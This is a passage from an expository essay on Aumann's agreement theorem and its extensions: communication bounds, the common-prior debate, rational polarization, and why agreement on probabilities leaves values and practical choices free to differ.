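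To see why, square an agent's estimate in each state and take the average over all states, weighted by the prior. This number can never exceed 1. Suppose Alice announces her estimate A and Bob's new estimate is B. By Hanson's result, B averages out to A wherever Alice would announce A, and it follows that

average of B² − average of A² = average of (B − A)².

As long as the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the right-hand side is greater than δε², so each message raises the average square by more than δε². Since the average square cannot exceed 1, there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

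In the four-state example, Agent 1's first estimate has an average square of 1/4. The average square is 1/3 for Agent 2's estimate after hearing it, and 3/8 for Agent 1's next estimate. The difference between the last two, 1/24, is the average squared gap between the agents at that point. Agent 2's final estimate also has an average square of 3/8, so no gap remains. A higher average square means a lower expected squared error, and Agent 2's expected squared error falls from 1/6 to 1/8 over the conversation. Listening therefore makes her more accurate on average, although it takes her further from the truth if the state is 2.

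Announcing an exact probability could take a great many digits, but Aaronson shows that short messages are enough. He introduces Charlie, an imaginary listener who shares the common prior and hears everything but has no evidence of his own. Alice and Bob can both work out Charlie's current estimate, so each needs only two bits to say whether their own is well above it, well below it or close to it. The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), though the bound Aaronson proves, which he did not try to reduce, is about 3,000 times larger.

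Agreement takes little communication because the agents only have to match each other's opinions. If Alice and Bob each hold n bits of evidence and want to approximate the true answer to a question that depends on both, they may need to exchange a number of bits proportional to n. But with the two random bits, they agree without exchanging any evidence.

Some questions require nearly as many announcements as the bound allows. Aaronson constructs one in which each agent has a long list of random plus and minus signs, and the answer depends on products of one agent's signs with the other's. When Alice's announcement reveals one of her signs, Bob learns how one of his own signs counts, and his estimate moves away from hers by 2ε. His reply reveals his sign to her, and her estimate moves away in turn. Each announcement settles one disagreement and creates another of the same size, so the number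 of announcements grows almost as fast as 1/ε². Two short messages would be enough if each agent instead sent one message about several signs at once, with more random noise added to each successive sign. Aaronson left open whether any question takes close to 1/ε² bits under every method of communication.

The probability 1 − δ comes from the agents' own prior. If the actual state is one they both thought very unlikely, the theorem does not guarantee quick agreement. Aaronson conjectures that for some questions, agreement in every possible state would require an exchange whose length is proportional to the amount the agents know. He describes his result as showing that both agents enter the conversation expecting to agree, and notes that people don't usually enter arguments that way.

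In larger groups, people may talk only to their neighbours. Rohit Parikh and Paul Krasucki proved in 1990 that everyone still ends up with the same estimate, provided that information can get from each person to every other and no channel of communication ever falls permanently silent. Aaronson adds a bound on how long this takes. Suppose there are N people and a message needs at most d steps to get from anyone to anyone else. If announcements spread from one person to everybody and then back again, every pair will probably be close to agreement after on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages. The shape of the network makes a large difference, since Nd² is 810 for ten people in a line but 40 if nine of them all talk to the tenth.

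### The cost of working out what to say

So far the agents have been able to do any calculation instantly. But if each has n bits of evidence, the number of possible states can grow exponentially with n, which soon makes it impractical to average over them all. Aaronson therefore also considers agents with limited computing power, who can only work out the answer to the question in any given state and pick random states that fit the evidence either of them might have started with.

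An agent like this can estimate her posterior from a sample. To interpret Bob's announcement, Alice samples states that she thinks possible. For each of these, she samples states that Bob would think possible, and so on, with one more layer for each message in the conversation. If her estimate is very close to the line between "high" and "medium", a small sampling error could make her send the wrong message. To solve this, Aaronson has both agents add a little random noise to every announcement. The noise hides the errors and at most doubles the bound on the number of messages.

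Aaronson requires the agents to imitate ideal Bayesian reasoners so well that a referee with unlimited computing power, who knows the actual state and reads the whole conversation, can barely tell the difference. He shows that they can do this with an amount of calculation that does not depend on how much evidence they have, but that grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even when ε and δ are both 1/2, so that the agents only have to come within 50 percentage points of each other half the time, the bound is more than 2^36,864 uses of the two basic abilities, a number with over 11,000 digits.

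Aaronson expects that a better analysis could greatly reduce the computation required. He also notes that real people can probably imagine states that fit what has already been said, whereas his agents must sample states blindly and discard most of them. He concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement and that different priors must explain persistent disagreement. His bound on the number of messages supports the first claim well. His result about computation supports it less well, because it shows only that the amount of computation does not increase with the amount of evidence, not that anyone could carry it out.

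Hanson had earlier studied agents who cannot do all the calculations but know what they are trying to approximate. Aaronson reports that Hanson proved, under certain assumptions, that if two such agents agree to disagree about some fact, they must also disagree about something that does not depend on the state of the world. More information about the world would not settle that second disagreement.

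### Whether people do this

*Public and Private Information* (McKelvey and Page, 1990) reports an early laboratory test. Participants first acted on their private information. The experimenters then published a statistic summarising everyone's actions, and the participants acted again in light of it. Repeating this would have led perfect Bayesians to pool all their information, but the participants pooled only some of it.

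People may keep disagreeing because they are bad at updating on any evidence, or because they do not trust other people's opinions as evidence. In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) were able to compare these explanations by giving participants some information directly and some only through other participants' actions. The participants had enough information to reach agreement, yet they went on disagreeing. They gave too little weight to what they could learn from others' actions, but not to information they saw for themselves. Andreoni and Mylovanov suggest that this may be because people are too sceptical about how well others make decisions.

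Averages can hide large differences between participants. In a blog post, *Disagreement Experiment*, Hanson quotes the results of an experiment in which some people disagreed in the first round when they should not have. They gave their own information more than ten times as much weight as other people's. The rest gave their own information 50% more weight than what they could infer from others' actions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hanson estimates that the first group was about a fifth of the participants, and he thinks the rest were roughly right to discount a pool of opinions that included the first group's.

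On Hanson's reading, most of the participants reasoned well and still had grounds to disagree. The conversations that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis describe depend on each agent being sure that the other has updated correctly. If a fifth of the participants have hardly updated, a good Bayesian who does not know which ones should move less towards any one participant's announcement, because it is weaker evidence.

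## Where priors come from and whether honest people can disagree

Aumann's theorem and the results about conversation all assume a common prior. Two people with different priors can tell each other everything they know and still assign different probabilities, even if neither has made a mistake in updating. How far the theorems apply to real disputes therefore depends on whether rational people must start from the same prior.

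### The Harsanyi doctrine

The game theorist John Harsanyi held that rational people assign different probabilities only if they have different information. This view, the *Harsanyi doctrine*, amounts to assuming a common prior, since people with different priors could have the same information and still disagree. Hellman traces the assumption to Harsanyi's 1967–8 work on games in which the players lack information, and notes that economists have made it almost everywhere since.

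*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) illustrates the usual argument for the doctrine with jurors. It would be disturbing if two jurors with the same information about a crime had different opinions because of personal characteristics unrelated to the crime. A juror who notices such an influence on her own opinion usually has no reason to think it makes her a better judge of guilt than the other juror.

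Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept that people have their own utilities but not that they have their own probabilities. Savage derived both from one person's preferences, so nothing in his theory makes utilities personal and probabilities shared. One reason to treat them differently is that the two jurors are trying to get the same fact right, while someone who prefers tea to coffee is not trying to get a fact right. This does not show that only one prior is reasonable, because two people can try to get the same fact right while starting from different priors.

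Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, questioned whether the doctrine makes sense in most real situations. In a card game, the prior describes what the players believe before the deal, when nobody has private information. Two jurors were never in such a position together. They have only their present beliefs, their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, took this objection seriously and looked for conditions that give the assumption a meaning without an earlier stage.

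We can always construct priors that would produce the jurors' present beliefs. Each prior then describes what a juror would believe if all she knew was that the actual state was one of those in the model. Cowen and Hanson point out that this is hypothetical, but no more so than other things we use to explain opinions, such as information sets. Aumann replied to Gul in the same year. According to Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Aumann argued that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs, so common knowledge of rationality implies a common prior. Someone who thinks that rationality permits several priors will reject the premise, so the argument does little more than restate the doctrine.

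The view that a prior is like a taste is the opposite extreme from Harsanyi and Aumann. On this view, no prior is more rational than any other, and a critic who thinks she is questioning someone's prior is really questioning his evidence. Cowen and Hanson reply that evidence rarely settles a question with certainty, so if every prior is rational, nearly every belief is too. A man could keep believing that fleas sing after almost any observation if his prior favoured it strongly enough.

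Most people impose some limits on priors. They expect someone's opinions on Monday and Tuesday to differ only because of what she learned or forgot in between, which means that her Monday self and her Tuesday self must share a prior. Cowen and Hanson ask why. If the reason is that the earlier self caused the later one, the same reasoning links parents to children and, through common ancestors, all humans to each other. But another reason may be that the two selves share a bank account, so a bettor who exploits a difference between them takes money from one person. Two strangers who offer different odds might also lose money as a pair, but neither has to care about their combined loss.

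*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* follows Morris in disputing the practical worry that economists could derive any result at all without common priors. It tries to show that models with different priors still rule out some results.

### Hanson's argument from origins

Hanson's 2006 paper argues for common priors without first assuming that the same information must produce the same beliefs. It starts from the premise that priors have causes, such as genes and upbringing. If a man convinced that fleas sing learned that scientists had given him this belief in a brain experiment, he would probably think it irrational to keep it. So a person's beliefs about the origins of her prior can affect whether she should keep it.

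The standard model cannot represent such beliefs. It gives each agent one prior, which is the same in every state, so an agent cannot consider what would have happened if she had received a different one. Hanson therefore enlarges the set of states so that each new state specifies both an ordinary state and each agent's prior. A *pre-prior* is a probability distribution over these larger states. It represents what an agent would think if she did not yet know which priors she and the others would get. No one has to have been in that position, and different agents can have different pre-priors.

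Hanson then requires each agent's pre-prior to fit her prior. Suppose Alice has the prior p and Bob has the prior p′, and let q be Alice's pre-prior. For every ordinary event E,

q(E | Alice has p and Bob has p′) = p(E).

If Alice starts from her pre-prior and learns who got which prior, she should end up with the prior she actually has. Hanson calls this *pre-rationality*.

Because Bob's prior does not appear on the right-hand side, Alice must think it provides no information about E beyond what her own prior provides. She must also think that her own prior would have given E a higher probability only in circumstances where E was more likely. Bob would have to believe the same with the roles reversed.

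Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose (the numbers are an addition) that Alice's prior for an infinite universe is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.3. Pre-rationality requires

- q(infinite | Alice has 0.8 and Bob has 0.3) = 0.8
- q(infinite | Alice has 0.3 and Bob has 0.8) = 0.3.

Suppose Alice also thinks that, whatever the size of the universe, nature was equally likely to have swapped the two priors. Then she learns nothing about the universe's size from finding out who got which prior, so the two probabilities on the left must be equal. But one is 0.8 and the other is 0.3. She can avoid the contradiction only by thinking that her prior has a special connection with the size of the universe, by rejecting pre-rationality, or by having the same prior as Bob. The argument uses only Alice's beliefs, so it holds even if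 Bob's pre-prior differs from hers.

The usual accounts of where people's attitudes come from do not support a special connection. If there were a gene for optimism, two siblings would have the same chance of inheriting it, and this chance would not depend on whether optimism was justified. Hanson thinks the same is true if children copy their priors from adults. A child who is better at learning from what adults say has more information, which the model represents with a finer partition, not a different prior. The argument does not rule out attitudes that the whole species shares, because these do not make people's priors differ.

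People learn about genetics long after they have formed beliefs, so someone with only a pre-prior would not have this knowledge. Hanson deals with this by adding the background information to both sides of the equation. He gave a less formal version of the argument twelve years later in a blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, where he says that someone with an unusual prior has to believe that "my prior had special origins".

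### Objections to pre-rationality

Wei Dai, who wrote two blog posts about Hanson's paper, objected with the example of a robot whose programmer flips a coin to choose its prior. Depending on the result, the robot will expect other coins to land heads either two thirds or one third of the time. Suppose it gets the two-thirds prior and knows how that prior was chosen. To be pre-rational, it would have to believe that the programmer's coin was correlated with all those other coins, and it has no reason to. Wei Dai concluded that pre-rationality requires an agent to believe that a rational process created her, and that this belief may be false.

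In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Abram Demski, who researches theories of rational agents, defends Hanson against part of this objection. He reads Hanson as asking people who discover a random influence on their priors to remove it, for example by moving towards the species average. On this reading, they don't have to believe that the random process was rational. Hanson replied to Wei Dai that the point is to consider the information in how you were created, whether or not your creator was rational.

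Wei Dai also complained that Hanson does not explain how an agent who is not pre-rational could become pre-rational. The robot is coherent and conditions correctly on everything it learns, but this never leads it to change its prior. Hanson answered that nobody has a complete method for becoming rational from any starting point, and that he was proposing one constraint among many. Demski compares this to game theory, where John Nash could define an equilibrium without explaining how players would reach one. But Demski adds that it will count against the idea if nobody ever finds a way to become pre-rational.

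His own main doubt is that an actual agent has a prior but no pre-prior, so it is unclear why she should accept a condition on pre-priors. He still shares the intuition that something is wrong with the robot. He imagines another robot whose memory cosmic rays sometimes alter, and thinks its designers should make it repair its beliefs when it finds evidence of damage. He also finds it less reasonable to average people's values than their beliefs when the differences are due to chance.

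A commenter on Demski's post asked whether averaging would make people more accurate. Suppose everyone rolls a die at birth and sets their prior for some proposition to a tenth of the number rolled, so priors run from 0.1 to 0.6 and average 0.35. It is not obvious why 0.35 should be a better guess than any other when all the priors are arbitrary. Another participant answered that averaging removes the random variation and leaves everything else unchanged. This lowers the expected squared error by about 0.03 whether the proposition is true or false. But this compares the average with a random roll. Someone with evidence that her own prior is better than a random one could lose accuracy by moving all the way to the average.

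Wei Dai's robot can be an ideal Bayesian reasoner, so if such reasoners must share a prior, it is because of some further requirement such as pre-rationality. Hanson's argument shows what people who accept that requirement must believe to keep different priors, but it gives much weaker grounds for accepting the requirement.

### What shared evidence does

Even if people start with different priors, shared evidence might bring them together. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time. Ann gives the 70% hypothesis a probability of 0.1 and Ben gives it 0.9, and they watch the same tosses. Each head is 7/3 times as likely on the 70% hypothesis, and each tail is 7/3 times as likely on the other, so for each of them

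odds after the tosses = odds before × (7/3)^(heads − tails).

The odds are the probability of the 70% hypothesis divided by that of the 30% hypothesis. They start at 1/9 for Ann and 9 for Ben.

| Heads minus tails | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's probability for 70% | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| Ben's probability for 70% | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.99998 |

If the coin does land heads 70% of the time, it takes about 25 tosses on average to get ten more heads than tails. By then, Ben's odds are still 81 times as high as Ann's, but both are almost certain and the gap between their probabilities has shrunk from 0.8 to about 0.002.

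Savage concluded from cases like this that a Bayesian who does not give the truth a probability of zero will eventually learn it, as long as the evidence is informative. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem that does not require anyone to learn the truth. Suppose two people see the same endless series of observations, and their priors give zero probability to exactly the same events. Then, with probability 1, their predictions about future observations *merge*, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event in the future of the series shrinks towards zero.

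Ann and Ben meet the condition. A third person who gave the 70% hypothesis a probability of zero would not, because she would be certain that the long-run share of heads was not 70%, and no number of tosses could change her mind. The statistician David Freedman found a less obvious failure. A person can give positive probability to hypotheses as close to the truth as you like, but zero to the truth itself. If the observations can take infinitely many values, her predictions can remain far from those of someone who knows the truth.

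Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, found that disagreement can also last when the Blackwell and Dubins condition holds. Two people may come to agree about what they will observe next and still disagree about what it means. For example, economists who read the same studies of peer effects may agree on what further studies will find, but an economist who doubted that peer effects matter is more likely to blame the data or methods when a study finds them.

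A variation on the coin example shows how this can happen. Ann and Ben now want to know whether a machine is of type A or type B, and they can watch how often it gives a signal. Ann expects the signal about 70% of the time from type A and 30% from type B. Ben expects 80% and 20%, and his prior for type A is 0.1. Suppose the long-run frequency is 70%.

If Ben is completely certain of his two percentages, he will become certain of type A, because 70% is closer to 80% than to 20%. Even after a billion signals, he will attribute the mismatch to bad luck. Acemoglu and colleagues find this implausible and instead assume that people give some probability to every possible frequency.

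Suppose Ben gives each frequency other than his best guess a probability inversely proportional to the square of its distance from that guess. A frequency of 70% is 10 points from his guess for type A and 50 points from his guess for type B, so he thinks it is 25 times as likely if the machine is of type A as if it is of type B. His odds on type A rise from 1/9 to 25/9, a probability of about 0.74. More signals cannot change these odds, because he already knows the frequency. Ann, who expected 70% from type A, is almost certain that the machine is of type A.

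Ben and Ann would still disagree if Ben were more confident in his guesses. A frequency of 70% would become less likely on both hypotheses, but in the same proportion, so the ratio would still be 25. They would agree for all practical purposes if his probabilities fell off much faster, as in a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 5 points, Ben would think a frequency of 70% is more than 10²⁰ times as likely on type A as on type B.

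Acemoglu and colleagues proved that, for any model in which two people are certain how to read the evidence, some vanishingly small doubt about how to read it would leave both nearly certain that their opinions will remain significantly different forever. Each can be nearly certain that she will learn the truth and that the other will not. This can happen even when they agree about which frequencies are likely.

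Doubt about how to read evidence is often reasonable. A university president deciding on a promotion may hear that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Five papers in it by the candidate would impress her more than three, but 2,000 would make her doubt what she had heard. Similarly, traces of radioactive material at three sites would suggest a secret weapons programme, but traces in every building in the country would suggest faulty detectors.

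Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that learning is a weaker justification for common priors than economists generally suppose. But when the doubt is small enough, opinions come very close together and stay there for a long time before the finer details of the evidence drive them apart. People with only ordinary amounts of evidence might never reach that last stage.

### Are most disagreements dishonest?

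Cowen and Hanson ask which priors people treat as rational and leave open which priors are rational. They call a disagreement *dishonest* if it arises mainly because the people involved fail to meet the standards of rationality they apply to others. Someone can be dishonest in this sense without lying or knowing that she is doing anything wrong.

"Are Disagreements Honest?" uses the example of John and Mary, who hear a noise and look out of different windows at a car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. If Mary takes John to be honest and to have the same prior as she does, his opinion is evidence about what he saw, and she has no good reason to give her own glimpse more weight just because it was hers. If her eyesight is better than his, both of them should give her observation more weight. If they don't know whose eyesight is better,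 they can pool what they know about that too.

The argument still works if John and Mary have common knowledge only that his estimate of the car's age is at least as high as hers. By the reasoning in Aumann's proof, both estimates have the same average over all the states compatible with their common knowledge. His estimate minus hers therefore averages zero, and since it is never negative, it must be zero in every one of those states.

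People nevertheless disagree all the time, and they can usually predict whether the other person's next opinion will be higher or lower than their own. Cowen and Hanson doubt that most of them are lying, since people generally feel that they believe what they say. Ignorance of the theory does not explain the disagreement either, because academics who know the theory still disagree, even with each other. The remaining explanation is that people have different priors.

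These priors cannot consist of detailed inborn opinions about everything because, according to Cowen and Hanson, people can form independent opinions on far more topics than there are bits of information in human DNA. But an inborn belief that one reasons better than other people would be enough to produce lasting disagreement. Mood, or the way someone first hears about a topic, can push an opinion in a random direction, and a person who trusts her own reasoning more than anyone else's will then keep it. Surveys suggest that people do overrate themselves. In one, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading people in their field.

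Suppose John's prior belief is that he reasons better than Mary, but he admits that he would have believed the opposite if he had been born as Mary. His prior then makes who reasons better depend on which of them he happens to be. Their intelligence and education could help predict which of them is right, but once John knows enough facts like these, it is hard to see how also knowing "I am John" could help.

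People apparently disapprove of such priors in others. They complain about a judge who will not step aside from a case he has an interest in, a school administrator who favours his own son for an award, or a manager who trusts his own judgement over that of better-qualified subordinates. They usually object that these people sincerely believe something flattering without enough reason. Cowen and Hanson conclude that people break the standard they hold others to, and don't notice because they deceive themselves.

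Cowen and Hanson also try to estimate how many people meet the standard. If a fraction f of N people meet it, and each person has C conversations long enough for two such people to recognise each other, then about f²CN/2 pairs should no longer disagree. They allow that honest disagreements might remain on matters such as values. With two billion people, a hundred conversations each and one person in 10,000 meeting the standard, the formula gives 1,000 pairs. They know of no such pairs, apart from some relationships that resemble those between fans or cult members and their idols.

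But 1,000 pairs among two billion people could easily escape notice, and so could the ten pairs calculated for two million academics with a thousand long conversations each. The calculation is more convincing against the claim that a larger fraction of people meet the standard. If one person in a hundred met it, the same formula would give ten million pairs in the world and 100,000 among academics.

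The evidence for the main charge is also indirect. People overrate themselves and criticise others for doing so, but this does not show that overrating themselves causes most of their disagreements. People may also disagree honestly because they know some others hardly update, as in the experiment Hanson discusses on his blog.

### How honest people could polarise

Cowen and Hanson rely on the idea that rational people cannot predict which way opinions will move, which the philosopher Kevin Dorst disputes. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) describes how he went to a liberal university in a city while his old friend Dan became a bartender in a rural town. Neither had strong opinions about guns at the time, but both could expect that Dan would become more confident that guns increase safety and that Dorst would become less so. The philosopher G. A. Cohen was in a similar position in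 1961, when he had to choose between Oxford and Harvard. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction between sentences that are true by meaning alone and those that are true because of how the world is, and most at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no opinion on the question, but he could predict what he would come to think at each place.

A standard Bayesian cannot make this kind of prediction. Her probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might rationally have tomorrow, a condition that philosophers call *Reflection*. If she expected to become more confident tomorrow, she should already be more confident today. Hanson's result about conversations depends on the same averaging.

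Dorst argues that Reflection can fail for rational people when their evidence is *ambiguous*, meaning that they cannot be sure what it is rational to conclude from it. In his example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and blanks can be completed to make an English word, as P_A_ET can ("planet"). A fair coin toss determines whether her string can be completed, and if it can, she finds the word half the time.

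If all Haley learns is whether she found a word, not finding one should lower her probability that there is one from 1/2 to 1/3. But Dorst thinks a string can also contain subtle hints that it forms a word, and that she should respond to these hints even if she can't be sure whether they are there. In his simplified model, the hints are present exactly when there is a word.

| | Chance | Probability of a word without hints | Probability of a word with hints |
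|---|---|---|---|
| She finds a word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word but she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12 |

Responding to the hints never makes Haley less accurate, and when she misses a word it makes her more accurate. But her average probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.58, because it is easier to recognise that a word is there than that one isn't. If she does many of these puzzles, she can predict that she will end up confident that more than half of the strings form words, although she doubts this now. She should expect each step to bring her closer to the truth.

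A standard Bayesian would object that Haley could check her own probability. If it is 2/3, the hints must be present, so there must be a word and she should be certain of it. Dorst answers that she may know her probability without knowing whether it is the rational one. Perhaps she responded correctly to a hint, or perhaps she only imagined one. He proves that Reflection must hold if people always know what it is rational for them to think and expect their updates to improve their decisions. So anyone who defends predictable polarisation as rational must reject one of these assumptions, and Dorst rejects the first.

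He suggests that political opinions can polarise in a similar way. People may find it easier to spot flaws in arguments against their views than in arguments for them, so when they look for flaws, they get clear evidence more often on one side than on the other.

Dorst and Hanson are both troubled that a person's opinions would have been different if her life had started differently. Hanson thinks that people who realise this should give up whatever differences are due to chance. Dorst wants to keep his opinions without claiming that he was rational and his friends were not, and his account lets him think that both he and Dan were rational.

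This is a good answer to the claim that predictable changes of opinion must be irrational or dishonest. It does less to justify disagreements that continue after people have compared opinions. In Dorst's simplest example, a person becomes certain of something in the good case, and in the bad case stays at 50% without realising that she has learned nothing. Her average probability rises from 50% to 75%, so Reflection fails. But she reasons like the woman who hears an alarm during a fire and draws no conclusion from silence. Samet proved that Aumann's theorem still holds for people who reason this way.

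Another reply to Cowen and Hanson is that people agree far more often than it seems. The blog post *Aumann-agreement is common* gives examples from a holiday in Norway. The author and his wife did not know when the ferry to Oslo left, so they read the times on a website and believed them. They planned to take a train from Bergen until someone told them that the line had flooded. In each case, two parties assigned different probabilities to something, and the difference disappeared as soon as one shared what it knew. People don't think of these as disagreements because they end so quickly. They remember the disagreements that last, which are mostly between people who do not trust each other.

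Commenters on the post objected that this is not what Aumann proved. The travellers adopted the opinion of someone who knew more, without common knowledge of anyone's posterior. One commenter added that trust can spread false beliefs as well as true ones, so widespread agreement is not evidence that people are updating rationally.

These objections are right about the theorem, but the point about memory still counts against Cowen and Hanson. They note that almost any two people can quickly find something to disagree about, which would be true even if the two agreed about nearly everything else. The post does not show that the lasting disagreements are honest, though it suggests a reason for some of them. In politics, people often want different things, and a listener who suspects that a speaker cares more about gaining power than about informing her has good reason not to treat his stated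 opinion as evidence.

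## Why agreement about facts leaves utility functions free

Suppose two people share a prior, each is sure that the other reasons correctly and speaks honestly, and they have talked until their posteriors are the same. They can still disagree about what to do, because they may want different things.

A town must decide whether to build a reservoir, and the probability of a drought is p. The table shows how much better or worse building it would be for three of the residents, relative to not building, which is worth 0 to everyone.

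| | Drought | No drought | Expected utility of building | Favours building when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | −2 | 12p − 2 | p is above 1/6 |
| Bob | 2 | −6 | 8p − 6 | p is above 3/4 |
| Carol | −1 | −6 | 5p − 6 | never |

A drought would ruin Alice's farm. Bob needs the water less than Alice does and cares more about the expense. Carol loves the valley that the reservoir would flood and would regret losing it even in a drought.

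Each person's utility scale is arbitrary, so Alice's 10 and Bob's 2 do not show that she would gain more than he would. Only the proportions within a person's row affect their choice. For Bob, an unneeded reservoir is three times as bad as a needed one is good, so he will build only if the odds of a drought are better than 3 to 1. For Alice, a needed reservoir is five times as good as an unneeded one is bad, so she will build if the odds are better than 1 to 5.

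### The independence argument

A model for Aumann's theorem consists of a set of states, a prior P, an information partition for each agent, an event A and the actual state. These determine the agents' posteriors and what is common knowledge between them. Aumann did not mention utility in his paper, but we can complete the description of the two agents by adding their utility functions, U₁ and U₂.

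The theorem rules out no pair of utility functions for agents who meet its conditions, even if the two are exact opposites. In any model where the premises hold, we can replace U₁ and U₂ with any other pair, V₁ and V₂. This leaves the prior, the partitions and the posteriors the same, so the premises still hold for agents with the new utility functions.

The unstated premises also leave utility functions free. The four that Lederman found concern priors, updating and knowledge. Adding common knowledge that both agents maximise expected utility would not restrict what they want, since an agent can maximise the expected value of any utility function. Adding common knowledge of each other's utility functions would not restrict it either, since two agents can know that their utility functions differ and keep them.

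The results about conversation depend on utilities in one respect, because they assume honest announcements and some utility functions give an agent a reason to lie. Utilities can therefore affect whether the agents come to agree about the facts, but that agreement does not bring their values any closer. Agents who distrust each other can also come to share a probability in other ways, such as by reading the same forecast.

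People can disagree about what someone wants, and this is a disagreement about facts. If Alice and Bob share a prior and have common knowledge of their posteriors for "Carol wants to save the valley", those posteriors must be equal. But Alice can be certain that Carol wants to save the valley without wanting to save it herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, the philosopher Charles Stevenson drew this distinction in the 1940s. He classed disagreement *about* attitudes as disagreement in belief, and said that people disagree *in* attitude when they have desires or aims that cannot all be satisfied.

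### Any beliefs can go with any values

Aumann's theorem places no limit on utilities. Savage's axioms, the standard account of coherent preference, do not tie an agent's utilities to its probabilities either, so coherent agents can agree about probabilities without agreeing about values.

Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, list five intuitive axioms and some technical ones. In words, the five are:

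1. The agent can rank all acts, and her ranking has no cycles.
2. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, her choice between them does not depend on what that outcome is.
3. Replacing an outcome of an act with a better one, in states to which she gives some probability, makes the act better. (This assumes that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state in which it occurs.)
4. If she would rather win a prize in the event of a drought than in the event that a coin lands heads, she would still rather do so if the prize were different.
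5. She is not indifferent between all outcomes.

Abdellaoui and Wakker label the fourth axiom "independence of beliefs from tastes". To see why an agent who maximises expected utility obeys it, let γ be the prize and β the outcome if she does not win it. Then

EU(γ if drought, otherwise β) − EU(γ if heads, otherwise β) = [P(drought) − P(heads)] × [U(γ) − U(β)].

The second bracket is positive for any prize she wants, so her choice depends only on which event she thinks is more likely. Her choices between bets can therefore show how she ranks the two events, whether the prize is a bicycle or a holiday.

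Everyone who maximises expected utility satisfies all five axioms, whatever her probabilities and utilities, as long as her utilities are not all the same. The technical axioms add two conditions. She must be able to divide any event into parts with probabilities as small as we like, which she can do if the states specify, say, the exact rainfall. Her utility function must also be *bounded*, meaning there is a limit to how good or bad outcomes can be. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) states Savage's theorem as the claim that someone satisfies the axioms if and only if she maximises expected utility with probabilities and utilities that meet these conditions.

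By the second direction, any probability function that meets the first condition can be paired with any bounded utility function that is not constant. An agent who ranks acts by the resulting expected utilities satisfies every axiom. If Carol came to share all of Alice's probabilities but kept her own utilities, she would be exactly as coherent as before.

### What changes when people agree on the odds

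Stevenson thought that most moral disputes involve both kinds of disagreement. In his example, a union wants higher wages and the company does not. They may also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen and how much the company can afford. Settling all these factual questions would not end the dispute if they still had different aims. The dispute would end once they wanted the same thing, even if they still disagreed about some of the facts.

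For the reservoir case, the next table gives the expected utility of building when all three residents agree on the probability of a drought.

| Shared probability | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.8 | 4 | 8.8 | 10 |
| Bob | −5.2 | −2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Carol | −5.5 | −3.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

Agreeing on a probability can end a disagreement about what to do. Suppose Alice starts at 0.9 and Bob at 0.5, so she favours building and he opposes it. If he hears her evidence and moves to 0.9, he favours building too. But if his evidence is better and she moves to 0.5, they still disagree about building. Once they share a probability, they choose differently only if it is between 1/6 and 3/4.

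The original disagreement cannot be divided into a part due to beliefs and a part due to values, because it needed both differences. Bob would have favoured building if he had had Alice's probability and his own utilities (1.2), and also if he had had her utilities and his own probability (4).

Alice's and Bob's values lead them to different choices only when they are uncertain about the weather, since both would build if they were certain of a drought and neither would build if they were certain there would be none. Alice and Carol disagree even when both are certain that a drought is coming, because building is then worth 10 to Alice and −1 to Carol. Stevenson gives the example of a boy who accepts everything his mother says about the dangers of football but still wants to play. More information about injuries would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree about the dangers.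 According to Oxford University Press's summary of one of Stevenson's essays, people's attitudes also determine which of their disputed beliefs are relevant. For example, the chance of a drought could change Bob's choice but not Carol's, because she would not build either way.

Agreeing on the facts can also create a practical disagreement. Suppose Alice and Bob have a common prior over 100 equally likely states, ten of which have a drought. A long-range forecast gives a warning in 16 states, eight of which are drought states. Bob has seen the warning, so his posterior for drought is 8/16, or 0.5. Alice has not seen the forecast and knows only that Bob has, so hers is 0.1. Both oppose the reservoir. Bob then tells Alice his posterior, and she moves to 0.5, as Aumann's theorem requires. Alice now favours building, but Bob still opposes it. If he cared only about stopping the reservoir, he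 would have done better not to tell her.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of initial agreement *spurious unanimity*, because people make the same choice for different reasons. He imagines a poor country with a traditional way of life, whose people all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to bring in so many goods, people and techniques that the old way of life will disappear. The others treasure the old way of life, but they expect the bridge to be just a convenience because they think their country is too small to attract the neighbour's businesses. If the second group came to share the first group's forecast, they would presumably turn against the bridge.

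The algebra is like that of the fourth axiom. Let act a lead to outcome c if an event E happens and to c′ if it does not, and let act b do the reverse. For each person,

EU(a) − EU(b) = [P(E) − P(not E)] × [U(c) − U(c′)].

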